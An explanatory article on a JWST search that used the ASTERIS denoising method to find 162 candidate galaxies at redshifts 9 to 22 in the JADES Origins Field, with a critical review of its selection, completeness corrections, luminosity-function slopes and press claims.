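Guo and colleagues used ASTERIS to search the 14-filter images of the JADES Origins Field (JOF) for some of the earliest galaxies in the universe. They found 162 candidates, about three times as many as earlier searches of the field. Searches for published spectra of the new candidates had found none by early December 2026, so the evidence for them still consists of brightness measurements through filters.

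### Redshift and the Lyman break

The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels. Light that left a galaxy with wavelength λ arrives with wavelength (1 + z)λ, where z is the galaxy's redshift. A larger redshift means that the light has travelled for longer and left the galaxy when the universe was younger.

A spectrum spreads a galaxy's light out by wavelength, so astronomers can measure the redshift precisely from features whose original wavelengths they know. But spectra of faint galaxies take a lot of telescope time, so astronomers first select candidates from images, using a coarser method. Hydrogen gas between the galaxies absorbs almost all the ultraviolet light from a very distant galaxy below 0.1216 μm, the wavelength of hydrogen's Lyman-alpha line. This leaves a sharp edge in the spectrum, called the Lyman break. At redshift 10, the edge appears at 11 × 0.1216 = 1.34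 μm. The galaxy is then visible in F150W and redder filters but missing from F115W and F090W, and astronomers call it an F115W dropout.

| Dropout filter | Redshift | Observed wavelength of the break (μm) | Age of the universe (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F115W | 9 to 12 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 540 to 360 |
| F150W | 12 to 16 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 360 to 240 |
| F200W | 16 to 22.5 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 240 to 150 |

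### Nearer galaxies that imitate distant ones

Hydrogen in the atmospheres of stars also absorbs light at wavelengths below about 0.365 μm. The resulting step in a galaxy's spectrum, the Balmer break, is at three times the wavelength of the Lyman break. An edge observed at 1.34 μm can therefore be a Lyman break at redshift 10 or a Balmer break at redshift 2.7.

The Lyman break removes nearly all the light on its blue side, whereas a Balmer break in a star-forming galaxy rarely dims it by more than 1.5 magnitudes (Donnan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2026, *JWST CAPERS*). The difference is obvious in a bright galaxy. But a galaxy with magnitude 31 on the red side of a Balmer break can have magnitude 32.5 on the blue side, which is too faint for the JOF images to show, so the galaxy looks like a dropout.

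Dust also causes confusion. It absorbs blue light more strongly than red, so a dusty galaxy looks steadily fainter at shorter wavelengths and can be invisible in the bluest filters.

Glowing gas can also make a nearer galaxy look very distant, because it emits much of its light in a few narrow lines. Donnan and colleagues describe a candidate with a photometric redshift of about 12 whose spectrum showed a redshift of 3.43. Oxygen lines supplied most of its light in F200W and a hydrogen line supplied most of it in F356W, which together resembled the very blue light of a young, distant galaxy. Such cases are easier to identify in the JOF because half of the filters used there are medium-width, and a strong line that brightens one of them should be absent from its neighbours.

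### Selecting candidates in the JOF

Guo and colleagues first added the denoised F277W, F356W and F444W images to make a detection image, since a galaxy beyond redshift 9 should be visible in all three. They ran Source Extractor on this image with a threshold of 1.3σ. They then measured each source in every filter, at the same position, within a circle of radius 0.1 arcseconds. A circle this small suits compact galaxies and includes little sky, but it misses some of the galaxy's light, so they corrected for the loss.

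They adapted their selection rules from Whitler, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The z ≳ 9 galaxy UV luminosity function*, a study of the larger JADES survey. An F115W dropout had to meet five conditions:

- It is at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in F115W than in F150W, a factor of 3.3 in brightness.
- Its S/N exceeds 2 in every wide filter redder than F115W, and exceeds 5 in more than half of the redder filters, counting F410M.
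- It does not appear in F090W.
- It is less than 1.0 magnitude fainter in F150W than in F277W, which excludes very red objects.
- The drop from F150W to F115W exceeds the drop from F277W to F150W by at least 1.3 magnitudes, so a steady decline caused by dust should not pass as an edge.

The rules for F150W and F200W dropouts are the same, moved to longer wavelengths.

A program called EAZY then compared the measurements in all 14 filters with model galaxies at redshifts from 0.01 to 22.5. The researchers kept a candidate if more than half of its redshift probability lay above 8, 11 or 15, depending on the dropout filter. They then inspected the remaining candidates by eye and removed image artefacts and sources contaminated by bright neighbours.

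Finally, Guo and colleagues used a more detailed fitting program, BEAGLE, to estimate each candidate's redshift and luminosity. They set the same three redshifts as lower limits, so BEAGLE could not return a nearby solution. The error bars in their candidate list therefore do not account for the possibility that a candidate is nearby.

Noise peaks are unlikely to pass all these tests, so real galaxies at the wrong redshift are the greater danger.

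### Why deeper images add candidates

Depth in the dropout filter matters as much as depth in the others. When a source's S/N was 1 or less, Guo and colleagues replaced its flux with the 1σ limit before calculating colours. If the 5σ depth in F115W is 30.7, the 1σ limit is 32.45, and a source can show the required drop of 1.3 magnitudes only if it is brighter than about 31.1 in F150W. With an F115W image 0.7 magnitudes deeper, sources as faint as about 31.8 in F150W can show the drop.

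Guo reports that ASTERIS increased the 5σ depth of the JOF from 30.3–30.8 magnitudes to 30.9–31.6, depending on the filter. The gain of 0.6 to 0.8 magnitudes is somewhat smaller than the gain in completeness for artificial stars. Whitler and colleagues list depths slightly better than Guo's starting values, 30.4 to 31.0 in eight filters, for the deepest 12 square arcminutes of their survey, using the same aperture size. The ASTERIS depths are calculated from the scatter between empty apertures, a method that can overstate how precisely a denoised image measures real sources.

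### The 162 candidates

The list contains 125 F115W, 33 F150W and four F200W dropouts. According to Guo, 75 per cent of these dropouts do not appear in the two earlier searches used for comparison, by Whitler and colleagues and by Robertson, Johnson and colleagues (2023, *Earliest Galaxies in the JADES Origins Field*).

Astronomers compare the luminosities of galaxies at different distances using absolute magnitude, the magnitude a source would have at a standard distance of 32.6 light years. The faintest ASTERIS candidates have an ultraviolet absolute magnitude of about −16, compared with −17 in the earlier work. At redshift 10, an absolute magnitude of −16 corresponds to an apparent magnitude of 31.5.

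Most of the new candidates are bright enough that earlier searches could in principle have found them. Only 54 of the 162 listed galaxies are fainter than the old limit of −17, while about 121 are new, so at least 67 of the new ones are within that limit. The earlier searches were probably very incomplete near their limit, and Guo adds that lower noise resolves cases in which astronomers could not tell from the old data whether a galaxy was near or distant. Other astronomers can therefore check much of the list in the ordinary stacks, where these sources should be faint but may still be detectable.

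The search recovered every galaxy in the field with a confirmed redshift in the earlier work, and every candidate that both earlier searches had listed. One of the confirmed galaxies is GS-z14-0, at a redshift of about 14.2. It has an absolute magnitude of −20.8, which makes it about 30 times as luminous as a typical new candidate. Its recovery therefore shows that the procedure does not lose obvious cases, but is little evidence of how well it finds faint ones.

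Based on the published numbers, some earlier candidates also appear to have dropped out. A threefold increase to 162 implies about 54 earlier candidates, but if 75 per cent of the ASTERIS list is new, only about 41 are on both lists. The difference is rough because "three times" is approximate. Some of the missing candidates may be galaxies whose estimated redshifts were lower in the denoised images.

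Entries 40044 and 14642 are probably the same object, because they lie 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of one pixel, and have nearly identical redshifts (12.11 and 12.12) and similar luminosities. If so, the field has 161 candidates, 32 of them F150W dropouts.

### From redshift 9.45 to 2.08

Denoising can reveal that a candidate distant galaxy is much closer than it first appeared. In the ordinary stack, one source had an S/N below 2 in F090W, which counts as a non-detection, and its best-fitting redshift was 9.45. In the denoised image, its S/N in F090W was 4.7, and the best-fitting redshift fell to 2.08.

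A secure detection in F090W rules out the distant solution, because at redshift 9.45 the Lyman break lies at 1.27 μm and no light should reach that filter, which ends near 1 μm. At redshift 2.08, the Balmer break and the absorption lines just beyond it fall between 1.12 and 1.23 μm, close enough to imitate the Lyman break, but some light remains at shorter wavelengths. The source was reclassified as a dwarf galaxy with an absolute magnitude of −11.1, and Guo and colleagues list it separately from the 162.

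Denoising also creates a risk of the opposite error, in which a nearby galaxy is mistaken for a very distant one. ASTERIS processes each filter separately, so it could weaken a nearby galaxy's faint light in the blue filter while preserving its brighter signal in the red ones, making the galaxy look like a dropout. The brightness tests found no systematic loss, but they used sources no fainter than magnitude 31.5 in a single filter, and the light that distinguishes a nearby galaxy from a distant one can be fainter than that.

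The ordinary F090W images could show whether this happened often. Averaging them at the positions of all 125 F115W dropouts would reduce the noise by a factor of 11, or 2.6 magnitudes, and reach a 5σ depth of about magnitude 33. If the candidates are all distant, their average flux in F090W should be zero. If one in five were an impostor of magnitude 31 in that filter, the average would be about magnitude 32.7, which should be detectable.

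### The candidate at redshift 17.08

The four F200W dropouts have estimated redshifts of 17.08, 18.42, 18.54 and 21.04. Whitler and colleagues searched for galaxies at redshifts of 16 to 22.5 over about 160 square arcminutes and found no candidates. The ASTERIS candidates have apparent magnitudes of about 31, faint enough for that search to have missed them.

Guo and colleagues examine the first one in detail. EAZY gives a probability of 0.9 that it lies beyond redshift 8. The alternative is a dwarf galaxy at redshift 2.1 with 25 million solar masses of stars and enough dust to dim its visible light by 4.4 magnitudes, a factor of 58. Its Balmer break would fall near 1.2 μm, far from the apparent edge at 2.2 μm, so dust would have to produce most of the resemblance to a Lyman break. In the manuscript, Guo and colleagues describe the identification as "more secure" as a result of denoising.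 They drop this phrase in the journal version but still state that the distant solution is far more probable.

A probability of 0.9 may not be enough, because it depends on an assumption about how common the two kinds of galaxy are. Guo and colleagues used no prior based on brightness, so EAZY treated a source of this magnitude as equally likely to lie at any redshift. The measurements then favour the distant solution by odds of 9 to 1. If the nearer kind is ten times as common, the odds become 9 to 10, a probability of 47 per cent. If it is a hundred times as common, the probability falls to 8 per cent.

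Nobody knows how common very dusty dwarf galaxies are. However, galaxies in general are orders of magnitude more numerous at redshifts of 1 to 5 than beyond 9, and Donnan and colleagues found that accounting for this difference greatly improves the selection of distant galaxies.

### What spectra have done to other candidates

Donnan and colleagues used spectra from CAPERS, a JWST programme that deliberately observed doubtful candidates along with strong ones. Its targets came from several catalogues, and each had a likely redshift above 8.5 in at least one of them. Of the 327 targets, 183 yielded a secure redshift, and only 48 of those were at 8.5 or higher.

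The table shows how often a stricter rule picked galaxies whose photometric redshift was roughly right, and what share of the 48 distant galaxies it kept.

| Selection rule | Correct redshifts | Distant galaxies kept |
|---|---|---|
| No prior on redshift | 35% | 79% |
| S/N above 5 and a clear preference for the distant fit (Δχ² > 9) | 69% | 51% |
| Prior based on the known numbers of galaxies | 77% | 69% |

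The quantity Δχ² measures how much better the distant model fits than the nearby one. If the two solutions are equally well defined, the 9 to 1 odds for the candidate at redshift 17.08 correspond to a Δχ² of only about 4.4. In CAPERS, 55 per cent of the candidates with a Δχ² above 4 had correct redshifts.

Agreement between catalogues also helped to predict which redshifts were right. About 7 per cent of the targets selected by only one catalogue had the right redshift, compared with nearly all of those selected by five or more. Most ASTERIS candidates also appear in only one search, but 7 per cent is too low an estimate for them. The CAPERS catalogues covered the same images at similar depth, so a candidate missing from most of them had usually failed the other catalogues' selection criteria. Many of the new JOF sources were too faint in the ordinary stack for other searches to assess properly.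 The JOF also has more filters than the CAPERS fields, which should help to exclude false candidates.

Candidates beyond redshift 13 have fared worse. CAPERS obtained secure redshifts for 33 candidates in this range, which showed that their photometric redshifts were wrong, and it confirmed none above 13. One candidate with a photometric redshift of about 17 turned out to be at 3.66. Five others, whose spectra another group had already reported, lie between about 3 and 6.5. They are either dusty galaxies with emission lines or small galaxies that have stopped forming stars, and they closely resemble the dusty dwarf that is the alternative explanation for the ASTERIS candidate at 17.08.

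The highest spectroscopic redshift on record, according to Donnan and colleagues in October 2026, is 14.44, for a galaxy called MoM-z14. CAPERS also observed this galaxy, but its Lyman break fell into a gap between the detectors, so the programme's failure to confirm anything above redshift 13 is partly bad luck. Ten entries in the ASTERIS list have estimated redshifts above 14.44. Even photometric redshifts that are roughly correct tend to be a little high, by 0.37 on average in the CAPERS sample.

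### Can anyone take spectra of the new candidates?

Most of the new candidates would be very hard to confirm with spectroscopy. CAPERS measured secure redshifts for most targets brighter than about magnitude 27.6, with exposures of 1.6 to 4.7 hours. A source of magnitude 31 is 23 times fainter. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of exposure time, it needs more than 500 times the exposure, or at least 800 hours. The spectrograph can observe many galaxies at once, and a strong emission line would be easier to detect than the Lyman break, but surveying the whole list is still impractical. A few of the brighter new candidates would be more realistic targets.

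Gravitational lensing offers another way to find faint, distant galaxies. *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study whose co-authors include Yuduo Guo, Hao Zhang and Mingyu Li, applied ASTERIS to the GLIMPSE images of the galaxy cluster Abell S1063. One galaxy magnified by the cluster, named GAR10 in the study, appears at roughly magnitude 28. Its absolute magnitude, corrected for the magnification, is only about −15.8, as faint as the faintest candidates in the JOF.

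ASTERIS played a limited role in this discovery. GAR10 met the colour criteria only in the denoised images. In the original images, light from a bright foreground galaxy contaminates its own. Yu and colleagues subtracted the foreground galaxy from the original images and made their final measurements there. A first fit to these measurements gave a redshift of 9.94, with an uncertainty of about 0.3. The conclusion that the galaxy is distant therefore does not depend on denoised brightnesses, a safeguard that the JOF search lacks.

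GAR10 is unusually bright in F200W. Yu and colleagues consider two possible explanations, extremely blue starlight from stars with almost no heavy elements or strong emission lines from very hot gas, but the filters cannot distinguish between them. The magnification is also uncertain. Their preferred model gives a factor of 43, with a range of 23 to 121, while an alternative gives about 10, which would make the galaxy 1.6 magnitudes more luminous. They have no spectrum yet, but one is feasible at magnitude 28 and would be the first direct test of a galaxy selected with ASTERIS.

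### Counting the galaxies that the search missed

From the candidates, Guo and colleagues derived a luminosity function, the number of galaxies per unit of volume at each luminosity. A plain count would be too low because the search misses many faint galaxies. They therefore gave each candidate a weight of one divided by its effective volume,

V_eff(M) = ∫ C(M, z) (dV/dz) dz,

where M is the absolute magnitude, C is the completeness and dV/dz is the volume of space per unit of redshift within the 9.08 square arcminutes of the field. If the search finds half of all galaxies with a certain luminosity, the effective volume halves and each one it does find counts double.

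Completeness never exceeds about 78 per cent, because some galaxies are hidden behind or blended with others. It averages about 10 per cent in the faintest bins, at −16.1 for F115W dropouts and −16.5 for F150W dropouts. Correcting for 10 per cent completeness would raise a count of five detected galaxies to an estimated 50. If the true completeness were 5 per cent, the estimate should be 100.

The researchers fitted the corrected counts with a Schechter function, a standard formula in which the number of galaxies follows a power law, rising towards lower luminosities, and drops steeply above a characteristic luminosity. The power law's exponent, α, is called the faint-end slope. At the faint end, the number of galaxies changes by a factor of 10^(−0.4(α + 1)) with each magnitude fainter.

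| Redshift | Candidates | Faint-end slope α | Increase per magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 125 | −2.45 ± 0.03 | × 3.8 |
| 12 to 16 | 33 | −2.28 ± 0.02 | × 3.3 |

Most candidates are far too faint to constrain the characteristic luminosity, so Guo and colleagues fixed it at an absolute magnitude of −20.32, the value from Whitler and colleagues, and fitted only the slope and the overall number of galaxies.

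The quoted errors look too small. For a power law, the random error in the slope is roughly 1/(s√N), where N is the number of galaxies and s is the spread of the natural logarithm of their luminosities. For the listed candidates, s is about 0.6 to 0.7, which gives errors of about 0.15 for 125 galaxies and 0.25 for 33. With errors of that size, the difference between the two slopes is not significant.

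An error in the completeness correction could matter even more. If the search found twice the share of galaxies at magnitude −16.1 that the correction assumes, and the correction at −18.1 were right, the slope between those magnitudes would flatten by 0.38. Guo and colleagues estimate a further uncertainty of about 20 per cent in the counts because one small field may contain more or fewer galaxies than average.

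### Before or after denoising?

To measure completeness, the researchers added artificial galaxies with realistic sizes, shapes and colours to the JOF images and repeated the search. They used 200,000 galaxies to test detection and another 1.26 million to test the colour selection. In the supplement, they describe the images as "the real JOF mosaic images" but do not state whether they added the galaxies before or after running ASTERIS. "Mosaic" normally means the combined image, and ASTERIS needs separate exposures, so the wording suggests they added the galaxies afterwards.

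The order matters because the network treats a galaxy differently from empty sky. An artificial galaxy added after the network has run sits on a background that is already smoothed, and the network cannot weaken it or change its shape. It is therefore easier to find than a real galaxy of the same brightness. If the artificial galaxies were added then, the calculated completeness is too high, which makes the published number of faint galaxies too low.

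False candidates bias the result in the opposite direction. The correction for missed galaxies amplifies this error because it multiplies every entry on the list, including the false ones, and counts each entry in the faintest bin ten times. The two errors could partly cancel, but they won't necessarily do so, and Guo and colleagues do not estimate what fraction of the list is false.

Adding the artificial galaxies before denoising is computationally feasible. Each occupied a cutout of 200 × 200 pixels. At the published speed, ASTERIS could process 200,000 such cutouts on four graphics processors in about 15 hours per filter, or nine days for all 14 filters. Adding artificial nearby galaxies with Balmer breaks and dust in the same run would also show how many of them are wrongly selected as distant galaxies.

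### Agreement with other counts

The slopes agree with those of Whitler and colleagues, who found values between −2.5 and −2.3 from 309 candidates at redshifts 8.5 to 12 and 63 at 12 to 16. They also reported more galaxies than expected between absolute magnitudes −18 and −17. Ordinary stacks therefore support the part of the ASTERIS conclusion that the early universe had more faint galaxies than theoretical models predicted. The two results are not fully independent, because the surveys overlap and the ASTERIS fit uses a borrowed value for the characteristic luminosity. Robertson and colleagues had earlier derived a luminosity function from the JOF itself, but only for F150W dropouts.

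ASTERIS adds the range from magnitude −17 to −16, where the correction is largest. The journal version claims an excess of galaxies at −16 and fainter, but the manuscript's wording, "down to" −16, fits the data better because the faintest bins are at −16.1 and −16.5.

The number of galaxies at higher redshifts is less certain. Donnan and colleagues report that recent large-area surveys with strict selection rules find a rapid decline in the number of galaxies beyond redshift 13, while searches with looser rules find many candidates there. The large surveys mostly detect luminous galaxies, so their results are compatible with a large population of faint ones. But the decline they find makes the four candidates beyond redshift 16 more surprising, so these candidates need stronger evidence than a 90 per cent probability calculated without a prior.

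### Are these the deepest images ever made?

Guo and colleagues do not claim in either version of their paper that ASTERIS produces the deepest space images ever made. In the manuscript, they call the JOF "one of the deepest" JWST datasets, but they omit this description from the journal version. China Daily reports that ASTERIS can "generate the deepest deep-space images ever produced", and Tsinghua University describes the result as the most profound "Extreme Deep Field" in human history.

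The denoised JOF images are deeper than ordinary stacks of the same field, as measured by the scatter between empty apertures, and a 5σ depth of 31.6 is exceptional. But the JOF is not the deepest field in every filter. It has 18.3 hours of F115W data and GLIMPSE has 39.1, so an ordinary GLIMPSE stack should reach about 0.4 magnitudes fainter than an ordinary JOF stack under an equally dark sky. Running ASTERIS on all the GLIMPSE exposures, as the team also did, should go deeper still. Any depth record would then belong to the GLIMPSE image rather than the JOF image that produced the 162 candidates.

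Because the ASTERIS depths are based on measurements of empty sky, a limit of 31.6 from ASTERIS is also not equivalent to the same limit from a much longer exposure. Tsinghua University credits the work with the first precise measurement of the luminosity function of extremely faint galaxies at redshifts 9 to 16. The work extends the measurement by a magnitude, but the result is not precise, because nine in ten galaxies in the faintest bins are inferred rather than detected.
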